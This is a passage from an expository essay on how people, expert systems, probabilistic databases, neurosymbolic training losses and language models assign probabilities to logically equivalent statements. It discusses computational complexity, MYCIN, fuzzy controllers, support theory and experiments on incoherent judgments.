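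More recently, *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (Wu, Lecomte and colleagues, 2026) made progress on a narrower problem, estimating the average output of a simple kind of neural network when its inputs are random. The usual method is to try many inputs and average the results. The paper instead starts from the known distribution of the inputs and calculates how it changes from layer to layer, using a technique from the 2022 paper. The calculation can include only averages, or it can add correlations between pairs of values, or relations among three or more. Leaving out one of these levels amounts to assuming that there are no relations of that kind.

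For networks of a fixed depth whose layers contain n values each, they proved that the method can reach a given small error about n times faster than sampling as n grows. In tests on networks with four hidden layers of 256 values, it needed less computation than sampling for the same accuracy, in some cases by a factor of more than 100. The networks were untrained and had random weights, and the theorems concern average error, not the six conditions. The result supports presuming independence and then correcting for known relations as a way of calculating, but it does not provide the general estimator that Christiano, Neyman and Xu were looking for.

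### Not noticing as an excuse

If people may give equivalent statements different probabilities until they notice the equivalence, it seems they can excuse any inconsistency by saying they hadn't noticed. Worse, the less someone thinks, the fewer requirements she has to meet. This objection is strongest against Hacking's version, in which the requirements depend entirely on what a person knows.

Gaifman's version partly answers this objection, because a proof within reach counts even if nobody has looked for it. But someone has to decide what is within reach, and a tired engineer may be able to find fewer proofs than a rested one. Logical induction has an objective standard that rules out missing the same kind of equivalence forever, but it permits any mistake that lasts for a limited time. Some philosophers keep logical omniscience as the ideal and say that people who fall short of it are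 less than perfectly rational, though not to blame.

In the pump example, the engineer can keep her estimate of 0.688 only by overlooking more than the equivalence, because 0.688 is also too low to be consistent with her own 0.8 for "the pump works". Showing her the truth table would test whether she had missed the equivalence. If she had, she will change at least one of her estimates. If she understands the table and still keeps both, lack of time no longer explains the difference. She must then be making a mistake or using her numbers for something other than the probability that the sentence is true.

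### The choice and order of arguments

A bounded reasoner has to stop at some point, and her estimate may depend on which arguments she has considered by then. In the table of revisions above, the engineer gets 0.98 for both wordings after considering both arguments, in either order. But if she has time for only one, she gives the second wording either 0.88 or 0.748, depending on which one she considers. Invariance to rearrangement, one of the six conditions, requires only that the same set of arguments always leads to the same estimate. It doesn't specify which arguments to consider first.

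Even a valid argument can make an estimate worse. Christiano and colleagues imagine three unknown quantities, each equally likely to be +1 or −1, so the best estimate of their sum is 0. Someone then proves that the first is +1, and the estimate rises to 1. If the other two are both −1, the true sum is −1, so the proof has made the estimate less accurate. This can happen by chance, or because someone who knows the answer reveals only facts that move the estimate away from it. An insurance salesman could mislead the engineer this way without telling her anything false.

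Bad arguments are a more serious problem, because an estimator that accepts arguments short of proof needs a way to reject the bad ones. One common method in number theory is to treat the primes as a random set in which each number x appears with probability 1/ln x. This underestimates the number of twin primes. One possible fix is to let people add any property they can prove the primes have, and then treat the primes as a random set with that property. Christiano and colleagues note that people could then reach any conclusion by choosing a suitable property. In 2022 they believed that every fully precise estimator then available would also accept spurious arguments for false conclusions, and their main open problem was to find one that would not.

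## What exact agreement costs and what working systems lose without it

An engineer can use a truth table to check whether the two pump wordings are equivalent, but a program that handles thousands of statements may have no method that easy. Its designers need to know how much computation it would take to give equivalent statements equal probabilities, and how much harm unequal probabilities would cause.

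### Why exact agreement is expensive

Two statements are not equivalent if one is true and the other false in any row of their truth table, and such a row is quick to check. To show that they are equivalent, a program has to rule out every such row, and no known kind of proof is always short. Computer scientists call the problem of deciding equivalence coNP-complete.

Testing whether two statements are equivalent is closely related to satisfiability, the problem of deciding whether a statement is true in at least one row of its truth table. Satisfiability is NP-complete. A solution is easy to check, but every known method of finding one takes exponentially long in the worst cases. A statement is true in no row exactly when it is equivalent to "A and not A", so a fast test for equivalence would also be a fast test for satisfiability and for the many scheduling and design problems that can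 be restated as satisfiability problems.

Checking whether a set of probabilities is coherent is NP-complete. If an expert gives probabilities only for atomic statements, they are always coherent, because multiplying them produces a distribution. Checking becomes difficult when she also gives probabilities for compound statements. If she gives probability 1 to each of a hundred "or" statements, her probabilities are coherent exactly when some possible world makes all hundred true, which is a satisfiability problem. Coherent probabilities always have a short proof of coherence. For 50 of them, some fitting distribution uses at most 51 worlds, but finding those worlds among trillions can be hard.

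Calculating an exact probability is harder still. If every atomic statement is independent and has probability 1/2, all worlds have the same weight, and a statement's probability is the share of worlds where it is true. Calculating it therefore means counting those worlds, which is #P-hard. Dalvi and Suciu (2007), in *Efficient query evaluation on probabilistic databases*, note that this holds even for statements without "not". Such a statement is true when all its atomic statements are true, so finding one world where it holds is easy, but counting them all is hard because the cases that make it true overlap.

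A program can give equivalent statements equal numbers with almost no computation by giving 0.5 to everything. The difficulty comes from also requiring the numbers to be informative. If a program gives equivalent statements the same number, and gives 0 to contradictions and to nothing else, we can solve any satisfiability problem by checking whether the statement's number is 0. This is true however the program calculates its numbers, so the difficulty isn't specific to probability theory.

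All these results concern the worst cases. Many statements that people actually write are much easier.

### One form for all equivalent statements

A binary decision diagram is a flow chart of yes-or-no questions about atomic statements. In 1986 the computer scientist Randal Bryant showed how to give all equivalent statements the same diagram. A program asks the questions in a fixed order, merges identical parts of the chart and removes any question whose answer makes no difference. Both pump wordings then become:

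1. Does the pump fail? If not, the statement is true.
2. If it does, does the alarm sound? If so, the statement is true. Otherwise it is false.

The program calculates the probability from the bottom up. The second question leads to "true" with probability 0.4, so the first leads to "true" with probability 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.4 = 0.88. For an alarm that catches 90 per cent of failures, the program uses 0.9 instead of 0.4 and gets 0.98. In the summer-school lecture *Probabilistic Databases*, Suciu (2013) lists these diagrams among the forms into which a program can compile a database query.

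The calculation takes one step per question, so it is fast if the diagram is small. Consider a factory with twenty machines, each with a pump and a backup. The factory stops if both fail on any machine. If the questions cover one machine at a time, the diagram needs 40 of them. If the questions about the pumps all come before those about the backups, it needs more than two million, because it must have a separate branch for almost every combination of failed pumps. Finding the best order is a hard problem, and for some statements no order keeps the diagram small. Bryant proved this for statements about the middle digit of the product of two binary numbers.

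Compositional rules avoid all this because they take one step of arithmetic per connective. They can even make a hard problem easy. Suchanek's *Probabilistic Soft Logic* considers conflicting statements with weights, such as "A" (7), "B" (10) and "not A, or not B" (8). The task is to choose truth values that satisfy the greatest total weight, which here is 18, with A false and B true. This task is at least as hard as satisfiability. But if A and B can have any degree of truth from 0 to 1, and "or" adds degrees up to a maximum of 1, a program can solve it in polynomial time (time that grows only as a fixed power of the problem's size). The best total in this example is still 18. The method only works if every rule is written as an "or" of atomic statements and their negations.

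### MYCIN's coarse numbers

The builders of MYCIN, a medical program that used certainty factors, knew that it could give different numbers to equivalent rules. *Uncertainty and Evidential Support*, a chapter of Buchanan and Shortliffe's 1984 book on the program, gives the example of "if A or B or C, then D", which a specialist could enter as one rule or as three. If A, B and C are all certain and every rule has a factor of 0.4, the single rule gives D a factor of 0.4. Applied in turn, the three rules give 0.4, then 0.4 + 0.4 × 0.6 = 0.64, then 0.784. According to the chapter, such a difference was unlikely to matter much in practice.

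In 1979 Bill Clancey and Greg Cooper tested how much MYCIN's certainty factors mattered. They rounded the factors in its rules from a scale with 1,000 steps to coarser scales, then ran the program on ten cases from an earlier evaluation of its meningitis rules.

| Steps on the scale | Cases with the same list of organisms | Cases with the same treatment |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 9 | 10 |
| 5 | 7 | 10 |
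| 4 | 8 | 9 |
| 3 | 5 | 9 |
| 2 | 1 | 7 |

With only two steps, every factor became 0, 0.5 or 1, and the program still recommended the same treatment in seven of the ten cases. The chapter gives several reasons. Chains of rules were short, and their premises were often certain, so multiplying factors along a chain changed little. Most conclusions came from a single rule, so the program seldom had to combine factors. One drug often works against many organisms, so the treatment stayed the same when the list of organisms changed.

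In his reply to Elkan, Chandrasekaran concluded that MYCIN would have done just as well with any of several other ways of handling uncertainty. That is plausible, given MYCIN's short chains of inference, but Clancey and Cooper's experiment didn't test it. They changed the numbers in the rules, but not the formula for combining them or the wording of the rules.

Wording could have mattered more where MYCIN added up weak evidence. The program treated a conclusion as unknown unless its certainty factor was above 0.2. Victor Yu, who wrote the meningitis rules, used many small factors such as 0.05 and 0.1. If three findings are certain and each supports a conclusion with a factor of 0.1, the conclusion gets 0.271 when they are written as separate rules, which is above the cutoff, but only 0.1 when they are joined by "or" in a single rule. When Clancey suggested in 1976 that the program was insensitive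 to its factors, Yu replied that this was certainly not true of the meningitis rules.

The chapter also concedes that MYCIN's task left room for error, because the system only had to find a group of leading possibilities and a treatment that covered them. If it had needed to name the single best diagnosis, there would have been reason to doubt that the one with the highest certainty factor was the best.

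### Why fuzzy controllers worked

A fuzzy controller converts sensor readings into degrees of truth for statements such as "the water is hot". It then applies rules such as "if the water is hot, close the valve a little" and converts the results into a valve setting. By the early 1990s such controllers were running camcorders and car transmissions. Elkan wanted to explain how they could work if the logic behind them had the flaw his theorem described.

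He answered that they hardly used the logic. A typical controller had fewer than 100 rules, and often fewer than 20. No rule used another rule's conclusion as a premise. Engineers developed the rules informally, so nobody replaced one wording with a classically equivalent one. The engineers or a learning program then adjusted the numbers until the device worked well.

This kind of tuning is difficult in most complicated systems, because someone who sees only the overall performance can't tell which part to change. It is manageable in a fuzzy controller because the controller has few parts, each part directly affects the output, and a small change in a number makes a small change in behaviour. Elkan argued that other systems of numerical rules would have these advantages too. He also searched databases covering more than 1.3 million papers published since 1988, and found no report of an expert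 system in use that relied mainly on fuzzy logic to reason about uncertainty.

Tuning can also compensate for a poor formula. If the chosen wording makes a premise's value 0.2 too low in the situations that matter, an engineer can strengthen the valve's response until the water temperature is right. That correction fits only that wording, so anyone who later rewrites the rule will have to tune it again.

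Hamid Berenji replied that the small number of rules was an achievement of fuzzy logic. A graded statement like "the water is hot" covers a wide range of temperatures and lets the controller interpolate between rules, so the controller needs fewer of them. He also denied that fuzzy controllers were always shallow. Controllers for a helicopter and a three-linked inverted pendulum passed results from one level of rules to the next.

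Berenji's first point supports the use of graded statements, but not min and max in particular. His second shows that chaining was possible, which is some evidence against Elkan's prediction that larger fuzzy systems would run into trouble. To find out how much the connectives contribute, engineers would have to keep a controller's rules, replace min and max, retune it and compare the results. Chandrasekaran thought the same difficulty affected all of artificial intelligence, including the probabilistic alternatives to fuzzy logic, because a program's success seldom shows which of its parts caused it.

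### Databases that rewrite queries

In a probabilistic database, each record has a probability of being correct. Suppose records R, S₁ and S₂ are independent and each has probability 0.5, and a query is true if R is correct and at least one of the others is too. The product rules give "R and (S₁ or S₂)" a probability of 0.5 × 0.75 = 0.375, which is exact because each record occurs once. The same rules give the equivalent "(R and S₁), or (R and S₂)" a probability of 0.25 + 0.25 − 0.0625 = 0.4375.

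Database programs routinely rewrite queries. Before running one, the program chooses a plan, which is an order for matching records and removing duplicates. Every correct plan returns the same records in an ordinary database, so the program can choose the fastest. But in a probabilistic database, the choice of plan can change the computed probabilities. Dalvi and Suciu give an example in which one plan produces a probability of 0.636 and another produces the correct value, 0.54. Such errors can rank the results in the wrong order.

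Their solution is to search for a *safe plan*, in which every step combines only independent results. Take the query "is there a reliable supplier who supplies some part?", with separate uncertain records of who is reliable and who supplies what. A safe plan has three steps:

1. For each supplier, combine the records of the parts they supply, using the rule for "or".
2. Multiply the result by the probability that the supplier is reliable.
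3. Combine the results for all the suppliers, again using the rule for "or".

The calculation uses each record once. Adding the condition that the part is in stock brings in an uncertain record for each part. A plan that starts with suppliers then uses a part's stock record once for every supplier of that part. A plan that starts with parts repeats the suppliers' reliability records instead. The new query has no safe plan, and calculating its exact probability is #P-hard.

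When a query mentions each table only once and every table is uncertain, a simple test separates the two kinds. Each unknown, such as "some supplier" or "some part", has a list of tables that mention it. A safe plan exists if, for every pair of unknowns, one list contains the other or the two lists share no tables. In the harder query, "some supplier" occurs in the reliability and supply tables, and "some part" in the supply and stock tables, so the lists overlap but neither contains the other. *The Dichotomy of Conjunctive Queries on Probabilistic Structures* extends the division to all queries that join conditions with "and", and proves that each is either solvable in polynomial time or #P-complete. Dalvi and Suciu found that hard queries were uncommon. Of the ten they considered from TPC-H, a standard business benchmark, only two were hard, and only when all their conditions were uncertain.

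The form of a query can also affect how long an exact answer takes. Beame, Li and colleagues (2013), in *Model Counting of Query Expressions*, found queries that a program can answer in polynomial time by using the structure of the query. If the program instead expands these queries into long formulas about individual records, the methods used by the best exact counting programs take exponential time.

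*Dissociation and Propagation for Approximate Lifted Inference* (Gatterbauer and Suciu, 2013) shows how to use the wrong answers from unsafe plans when no safe plan exists. An unsafe plan in effect treats repeated uses of a record as independent copies. For queries without "not", this can only raise the probability. In the example with R, S₁ and S₂, with probabilities r, s and t, the expanded wording is too high by r·s·t·(1 − r), which is never negative. (This holds only if the copies are not joined directly by "and", since "R and R" would lower the number.) Every plan therefore gives an upper limit, and the lowest is the best estimate.

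The pump example doesn't have this guarantee, because its second wording contains both B and "not B". Repetition made that estimate too low.

Gatterbauer and Suciu tested whether their estimates put answers in the right order. They generated a one-gigabyte TPC-H database, gave its records random probabilities, and ranked 25 nations by how likely each was to have suppliers of certain parts. They scored each ranking by comparing its top answers with those of the exact ranking, at every cutoff from one to ten. A perfect ranking scores 1 and a random one about 0.22. Over 28 choices of parts, their method averaged 0.997. Ranking nations by the number of matching combinations, without using the probabilities, averaged 0.520.

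That score was nearly perfect because one of the two plans usually repeated very few records, so the average was below 1.1 copies per record. To study heavier repetition, Gatterbauer and Suciu also ranked the nations using each plan separately.

| Average probability of a record | Average copies per record | Ranking score |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 5 | 0.997 |
| 0.25 | 2 | 0.967 |
| 0.50 | 1.1 | 0.968 |
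| 0.50 | 2 | 0.894 |
| 0.50 | 5 | 0.833 |

Estimating the probabilities from 10,000 random samples scored 0.964 under conditions that suited sampling. The new method was also much faster than exact calculation. It took 3 seconds on one query, while an exact program took 780.

These scores measure only whether the estimates are in the right order. If every estimate were twice the true probability, the ranking would still be perfect, but an insurer who set prices from them would overcharge and lose customers.

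### Neural networks that learn from rules

A neural network that solves Sudoku puzzles from pictures might output a probability for each digit in each square. During training, a program repeatedly adjusts the network to reduce a penalty for wrong answers. Researchers can add a second penalty for breaking the rules of Sudoku, which helps when few pictures have labels. To calculate this second penalty, the program has to turn a logical rule into a formula that takes the network's probabilities as inputs. Many researchers write the formula with the connectives of fuzzy logic.

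Training depends on the formula's slope, which is how much the rule's score changes when one of the network's outputs changes slightly. Equivalent wordings can have different slopes. Suppose the rule is "if the pump fails, the alarm sounds", and a network gives "the pump fails" a probability of 0.2 and "the alarm sounds" a probability of 0.4. The table shows how fast each wording's score changes as each output rises. The Łukasiewicz formulas are a + b − 1 for "and", with a minimum of 0, and a + b for "or", with a maximum of 1.

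| Connectives | "not (A and not B)": slope for A, for B | "B, or (not A and not B)": slope for A, for B |
|---|---|---|
| Product | −0.6, +0.2 | −0.36, +0.04 |
| Min/max | −1, 0 | 0, −1 |
| Łukasiewicz | 0, 0 | −1, 0 |

Training moves the outputs in whichever direction raises the score. With the min/max rules and the second wording, training would make the network *less* confident that the alarm sounds, the opposite of what whoever wrote this rule would expect. The product rules do the same if the alarm's probability starts at 0.3 instead of 0.4. With the Łukasiewicz rules, the first wording has no effect, because 0.2 + 0.6 is less than 1, so the value of "A and not B" stays at 0 if either output changes slightly. *logLTN* (2023) gives this as a reason those rules are unsuitable for training.

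Training on a rule that is always true can also change the network. *Evaluating Relaxations of Logic for Neural Networks* (2021) calculates that "if A then A" scores 1 − a + a² under the product rules, where a is the score the network gives A. The result is only 0.75 when a is 0.5, so training would push a towards 0 or 1 without any evidence. The Łukasiewicz rules, and a version of the product rules that defines "if" differently, gave full scores to more logical truths than the other rules compared. But the Łukasiewicz rules often give the network no signal to learn from, so respecting logic does not guarantee good training.

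Experiments support the same conclusion. *Analyzing Differentiable Fuzzy Logic Operators* (2020) compared many connectives, both mathematically and by training networks with labels for only some of the examples. Emile van Krieken's thesis, *Optimisation in Neurosymbolic Learning Systems* (2024), reports that the best combination used logically unrelated connectives and gave up many equivalences. It also describes an imbalance that the table shows. In the first wording under the product rules, the slope for A is three times as steep as the slope for B. Training can therefore satisfy the rule more easily by lowering the probability that the pump fails than by raising the probability of the alarm. A new definition of "if" that balanced the two effects outperformed the others.

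*Semantic loss*, which Xu and colleagues introduced in 2018, does not depend on how a rule is worded. It treats the network's outputs as independent probabilities, adds up the weights of the worlds where the rule holds, and uses minus the logarithm of the total as the penalty. Both wordings of the pump rule therefore have a penalty of 0.128 and the same slopes, whereas the product rules would give the second wording a penalty of 0.374.

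This requires an exact probability, and therefore all the computation described above. A program can reduce that computation by compiling the rule into a circuit, a relative of the decision diagram, and reusing it throughout training. *The DeepLog Neurosymbolic Machine* (2025) notes that fuzzy methods generally need less computation because they skip this step. The difference disappears when a rule's alternatives already exclude each other, as when a network adds handwritten digits. In the paper's tests of fuzzy connectives, the product rules generally trained best. The min/max and Łukasiewicz rules often gave no signal, although this mattered much less when the network also learned directly from labels.

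*Auto-Formalizing Neuro-Symbolic Predictors* (2026) used language models to write the logical rules and then trained networks on them. When a language model's formula was equivalent to the correct one, adding semantic loss never made the network's predictions less consistent with the rules. On one task, consistency rose from 0.06 to between 0.88 and 0.97. Accuracy hardly changed on average, though it rose by 0.11 to 0.15 on Sudoku, where the rules restrict the answers most. Semantic loss can therefore be useful, but the comparison was with training without the rule, not with a fuzzy version of it, so the results don't show how much of the benefit comes from treating equivalent formulas alike.

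The harm that wording can do in training is also limited, because the product and min/max rules both agree with the truth table when every input is 0 or 1. The gap between equivalent wordings therefore disappears as a network's outputs approach 0 or 1. By then, though, a misleading gradient may have pushed those outputs toward the wrong answer.

### When the difference does damage

The database example shows how the error grows. Suppose a conclusion requires R and at least one of several other statements, S₁, S₂ and so on, all independent with probability 0.5. A program that works through the rules "if R and S₁", "if R and S₂" and so on uses R again in every rule.

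| Number of rules | Correct probability | Product rules, one rule at a time |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.250 | 0.250 |
| 2 | 0.375 | 0.438 |
| 5 | 0.484 | 0.763 |
| 10 | 0.500 | 0.944 |

With five or more rules, the estimate is higher than the probability of R, even though every rule requires R. This happens because R is repeated, and longer chains of steps are more likely to use something twice. The error is smaller when the probabilities are small. If every statement in the table had a probability of 0.05, the estimate after ten rules would be 0.025, compared with a correct value of 0.020.

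An engineer could tune the system by lowering the probability of R to 0.134, which corrects the result for ten rules but lowers the result for one rule from the correct 0.25 to 0.067. Tuning therefore works well for a device that always evaluates the same few rules in the same form, as Elkan's controllers did. A database has to answer queries nobody has seen before and may choose a new plan for each, so its error isn't fixed and an engineer can't tune it away.

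## How people and language models judge equivalent statements

Psychologists have to infer how people judge probabilities by studying their answers. People who give equivalent statements different probabilities may be using a faulty rule, making random errors, or reacting to the wording. These explanations predict different patterns in the answers, and researchers have recently begun to look for similar patterns in language models.

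### Judging descriptions

Support theory is the best-known explanation based on wording. Tversky and Koehler (1994), in *Support Theory*, proposed that people attach probabilities to descriptions of events, so two descriptions of one event can get different probabilities. Each description F has a support s(F), which is the strength of the evidence that it brings to mind. The judged probability that F is true rather than its alternative G is

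P(F rather than G) = s(F) / (s(F) + s(G)).

Listing the cases of an event usually increases its support, because the list reminds people of cases they had forgotten or makes the cases more vivid. Suppose "the pump fails" has a support of 2 and "the pump works" has 8. The judged probability of failure is then 2/10, or 0.2. If "the motor burns out, a seal leaks or something else stops the pump" has a support of 3, the judged probability of the same failure rises to 3/11, or about 0.27. Listing the ways the pump could keep working would lower that probability again.

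In one experiment, participants estimated the probability that a death in the United States had a particular cause. One group judged natural causes as a whole and gave them an average probability of 58 per cent. Another group judged natural causes in parts and gave 22 per cent to heart disease, 18 per cent to cancer and 33 per cent to other natural causes, a total of 73 per cent. Natural causes accounted for more than nine in ten American deaths at the time, so the second group's total was closer to the truth.

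That experiment compares one judgement with the sum of three. *Diversity Effects in Subjective Probability Judgment*, by Hadjichristidis, Geipel and Pillai, describes a 1997 test by Rottenstreich and Tversky that compared two equivalent wordings directly. One group judged the probability that a trial would not end in a guilty verdict. The other judged the probability of "either a not guilty verdict or a hung jury", and gave a higher median answer.

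The second pump wording, "either the alarm sounds, or the pump keeps working and the alarm stays silent", also lists cases. Support theory therefore suggests that people would usually give it a higher probability than the first wording. The product rules instead lower the estimate from 0.88 to 0.688.

However, listing cases doesn't always raise the judged probability. *Typical versus atypical unpacking and superadditive probability judgment* (Sloman, Rottenstreich and colleagues, 2004) found that listing typical cases had no effect and listing atypical ones lowered it. For example, people thought death from "pneumonia, diabetes, cirrhosis, or any other disease" less likely than death from "a disease". The researchers attributed this to people thinking mainly of the listed cases and neglecting more common ones they would otherwise have considered. Support theory in its original form can't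 explain this result, because it implies that reminding people of a case can only add support.

The variety of the examples also matters. In four experiments with 1,115 people, Hadjichristidis and colleagues found that lists of varied examples got higher probabilities overall than lists of similar ones. One question was how likely an Italian businessman was to travel to "Warsaw, Budapest, Prague or some other European city". Another listed Warsaw, Marseilles and Helsinki instead. A participant might have taken the first question to be about eastern Europe only, in which case a lower answer would be correct. To discourage this reading, the researchers spelled out the alternative in the questions, which was not travelling to any European city.

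The formula also implies that the probabilities of a statement and its opposite add up to 1. Macchi, Osherson and Krantz found exceptions in *A note on superadditive probability judgment*. They asked some people how likely it was that alcohol freezes at a lower temperature than petrol, and asked others how likely the reverse was. The average answers added up to less than 1. Idson, Krantz and colleagues found totals both above and below 1 in *The Relation between Probability and Evidence Judgment*. Support theory correctly predicts that wording matters, but it doesn't reliably predict whether the total will be above or below 1.

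### Random errors in reading memory

In *Surprisingly Rational*, Costello and Watts (2012) argued that people follow probability theory but make random errors. In their model, a person estimates the probability of rain by recalling past days and counting the rainy ones. Memory records whether it rained on each day, but the person misreads each record with probability d.

If the true share of rainy days is P, the person correctly counts a share (1 − d) of them and wrongly counts a share d of the dry days. The average estimate is therefore

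P(1 − d) + (1 − P)d = (1 − 2d)P + d.

This pulls every estimate towards one half. If d is 0.25, a probability of 0.2 becomes 0.35 on average, and 0.88 becomes 0.69. Compound events such as "rain and wind" have marks of their own, so the person never calculates them from the probabilities of their parts. The errors are in the inputs, not in the structure of the calculation, as they were in the pump example.

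Costello and Watts used combinations of estimates in which these errors should cancel or leave a known remainder. Two of them are:

- The *overlap sum*, P(A) + P(B) − P(A and B) − P(A or B). Probability theory makes it zero. Each estimate contributes one d, and with two added and two subtracted, the errors cancel. The average should still be zero.
- The *split sum*, P(A and B) + P(A and not B) − P(A). Probability theory makes this zero too, but two of the estimates are added and only one is subtracted. The average should be d.

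The table works this out for the pump and the alarm, assuming that they are independent and d is 0.25.

| Statement | True probability | Average estimate |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.20 | 0.35 |
| B | 0.40 | 0.45 |
| A and B | 0.08 | 0.29 |
| A or B | 0.52 | 0.51 |
| A and not B | 0.12 | 0.31 |
| **Overlap sum** | 0 | 0.35 + 0.45 − 0.29 − 0.51 = **0** |
| **Split sum** | 0 | 0.29 + 0.31 − 0.35 = **0.25** |

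In their first experiment, 83 people estimated the probabilities of Irish weather such as "cloudy", "cloudy and cold" and "cloudy or cold". The overlap sum averaged 0.66 on a scale from 0 to 100, but individual sums varied widely (standard deviation 27). The same people often broke the rules of probability. They rated an "and" statement as more probable than one of its parts in 49 per cent of cases (the conjunction fallacy), and an "or" statement as less probable than one of its parts in 51 per cent (the disjunction fallacy).

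A second experiment, with 66 people, also asked about combinations such as "cloudy and not cold". The overlap sum averaged −3.9 and the split sum 26.5, which suggests that people misread about a quarter of the marks. Another sum that should be zero, P(A) + P(B and not A) − P(B) − P(A and not B), equals the split sum for B minus the split sum for A. From the table in Costello and Watts, its average is 26.23 − 26.50 = −0.27, but they report 3.82. Averaging the reported value with the overlap sum gives almost exactly zero, while using the corrected value gives about −2, which is still small.

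### What the cancelling errors can't settle

Several compositional rules make the overlap sum zero, although Costello and Watts argue that rules of thumb can't explain it because errors would cancel only for someone who follows probability theory. One such rule is averaging, in which people give "A and B" or "A or B" a probability between those of A and B. Carlson and Yates (1989), in *Disjunction Errors in Qualitative Likelihood Judgment*, found that people's mistakes with "or" fitted such a process. They also ruled out the explanation that people read "or" as "one or the other but not both".

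The table uses 0.2 for A and 0.4 for B, except in the last row, which gives the averages from the second weather experiment.

| Method | Overlap sum | Split sum |
|---|---|---|
| Product rules | 0 | 0 |
| Min/max rules | 0 | 0.2 |
| Plain averaging | 0 | 0.5 |
| Noisy memory, d = 0.25 | 0 | 0.25 |
| People's answers | −0.04 | 0.265 |

The overlap sum can't be used to distinguish these methods. The psychologists Håkan Nilsson, Peter Juslin and Anders Winman made a similar point in a 2016 reply to Costello and Watts. The split sum is more informative, because plain averaging makes it 0.5 for any A and B, about twice the observed value. However, Nilsson and Juslin had already proposed a weighted version, which gives more weight to the less probable part for "and" and to the more probable part for "or". If the heavier weight is three quarters, the split sum falls to between 0.25 and 0.5, depending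 on the events.

Individual differences give some evidence against averaging. Costello and Watts found that people with a higher estimated rate of random error, d, committed more conjunction fallacies (a correlation of 0.57) and more disjunction fallacies (0.43). If people averaged, more random error should lead to fewer fallacies. The average of two different numbers is always above the lower one, so a person who averaged without random error would commit the conjunction fallacy almost every time. Random errors would sometimes push the answer below the lower number and hide the fallacy. Part of the conjunction correlation is built in, though, because a high answer for "A and B" raises both the estimate of d and the chance of a fallacy.

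A better test would compare pairs of events that have the same individual probabilities but are related differently. A compositional rule must give both pairs the same answer, but a person who counts remembered days should notice that rain comes with clouds more often than with sunshine.

Random errors explain the result for causes of death. The model predicts that three separate estimates will add up to 2d more than a single estimate of the whole, so a difference of 15 percentage points requires a d of only 0.075. But random errors can't explain the verdicts. If two wordings describe the same event, the person reads the same marks for both, and the errors should average out to the same value, so a consistent difference between the wordings must have another cause.

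The most famous example of the conjunction fallacy is also hard to explain by random error alone. In 1983 Tversky and Daniel Kahneman described Linda, an outspoken philosophy graduate concerned with discrimination. In some versions, more than 80 per cent of participants ranked "Linda is a bank teller and active in the feminist movement" as more likely than "Linda is a bank teller". If random error affects both judgments equally, the fallacy rate can't exceed 50 per cent. Costello and Watts attribute the excess to flaws in the task, because studies that control for them usually find rates between 10 and 50 per cent.

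The effect also appears when different people judge the two statements, even though random errors should then largely average out. In a preregistered replication with 1,032 people, Feldman found the effect for Linda but not for a second character, James. The noise model could allow for more misreading of "and" statements, which would raise their average. But if "and" and "or" statements both had more noise than simple ones, the errors in the overlap sum would no longer cancel unless the probabilities of A and B added up to 1.

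People can commit the fallacy even when they see the logical relation, so a lack of logical omniscience doesn't always excuse it. One participant in an earlier betting experiment knew that the single event was always the right choice, but said that "sometimes I'm really drawn to the double one".

### Small samples instead of misreading

In 2020 Jian-Qiao Zhu, Adam Sanborn and Nick Chater proposed that the pull towards one half is a sensible correction. In their model, the Bayesian sampler, a person imagines N cases, counts the number S in which the statement is true, and answers (S + β)/(N + 2β). The constant β stops small samples from producing extreme answers. For example, if β is 2, someone who imagines four nights without a pump failure estimates the probability of a failure as 2/8, or 0.25, instead of 0.

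The average answer is (N·P + β)/(N + 2β). This equals the noise formula when d = β/(N + 2β), and d is 0.25 in the example. The two models predict the same averages for simple statements and for those with "and" or "or", so the weather experiments can't distinguish between them.

The original noise model and the sampler differ in how much repeated answers should vary. In the noise model, a person reads the whole memory each time, and the variance is the same for every event. In the sampler, answers vary most for events with a probability near one half. With N = 4 and β = 2, the standard deviation is 0.125 for a probability of 0.5 and 0.075 for a probability of 0.1. *Incoherent Probability Judgments in Large Language Models* (Zhu and Griffiths, 2024) notes that people's repeated judgements show the sampler's pattern. But someone who checked only a few memories, and misread some of them, would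 produce a similar pattern.

Conditional probabilities provide another test of the two models. To estimate how often the alarm sounds when the pump fails, a sampler imagines only nights when it fails. A person with a noisy memory sometimes misreads which nights had failures, and so includes some nights without one. In two experiments, Zhu, Sanborn and Chater found that the sampler model predicted average answers better. Which model better fitted the spread of individual answers depended on how many samples people were assumed to take.

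### Language models and the word "not"

Researchers can test equivalent wordings directly on language models, because they can ask each question separately so that earlier answers don't influence later ones. Li, He and Li (2026), in *Beyond Calibration*, used 160 items, each with three possible labels. In 100 of them, the labels "entailment", "neutral" and "contradiction" described the relation between two sentences. The other 60 concerned the conclusions of medical research. For each label X, they asked whether the label was X, whether it was not X, and whether it was one of the other two, Y or Z. The last two questions are equivalent because exactly one label applied to each item.

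Li and colleagues compared two models. Jev, from the company TypeSafe, answers with a probability instead of text. Qwen3.8-27B is an ordinary language model with freely available weights, and they obtained its probabilities in two ways. They measured the probability that the first word of its answer would be "yes" rather than "no", and they also asked it to write down a probability.

The probabilities for "X" and "not X" should add up to 1. On average, their sum was off by 0.064 for Jev, 0.293 for Qwen's first word and 0.122 for Qwen's written answers. In 196 of the 480 pairs, Qwen's first word favoured "no" for both the statement and its negation. Answers to the equivalent questions "not X" and "Y or Z" differed by an average of 0.060 for Jev and 0.106 for Qwen's first word. Both models tended to give "Y or Z" a lower probability than "not X", the opposite of what support theory predicts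 for people.

Since exactly one label applies, coherent answers must average 1/3 for "X" and 2/3 for each of the other two questions. The table shows the actual averages and those the noise formula gives when d is 0.14.

| | X | not X | Y or Z |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coherent | 0.333 | 0.667 | 0.667 |
| Noise formula, d = 0.14 | 0.380 | 0.620 | 0.620 |
| Jev | 0.380 | 0.674 | 0.624 |
| Qwen, first word | 0.238 | 0.498 | 0.435 |
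| Qwen, written answer | 0.342 | 0.713 | not asked |

Jev's averages for "X" and "Y or Z" fit a simple pull towards one half, but its average for "not X" doesn't. Qwen's first-word averages are too low for all three questions, so symmetrical errors can't explain them. Both the wording of the question and the way of obtaining the probability affect the estimate. Randomness was a small part of the problem. When Li and colleagues repeated identical questions to Jev, the variation in its answers accounted for a violation of only about 0.013.

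They used only one wording for each kind of question, so some of the differences may come from sensitivity to phrasing in general rather than to logical words. Better models may also be more consistent. Li and colleagues cite a 2026 comparison with human judges in which GPT-5's probabilities for a statement and its negation added up to almost exactly 1.

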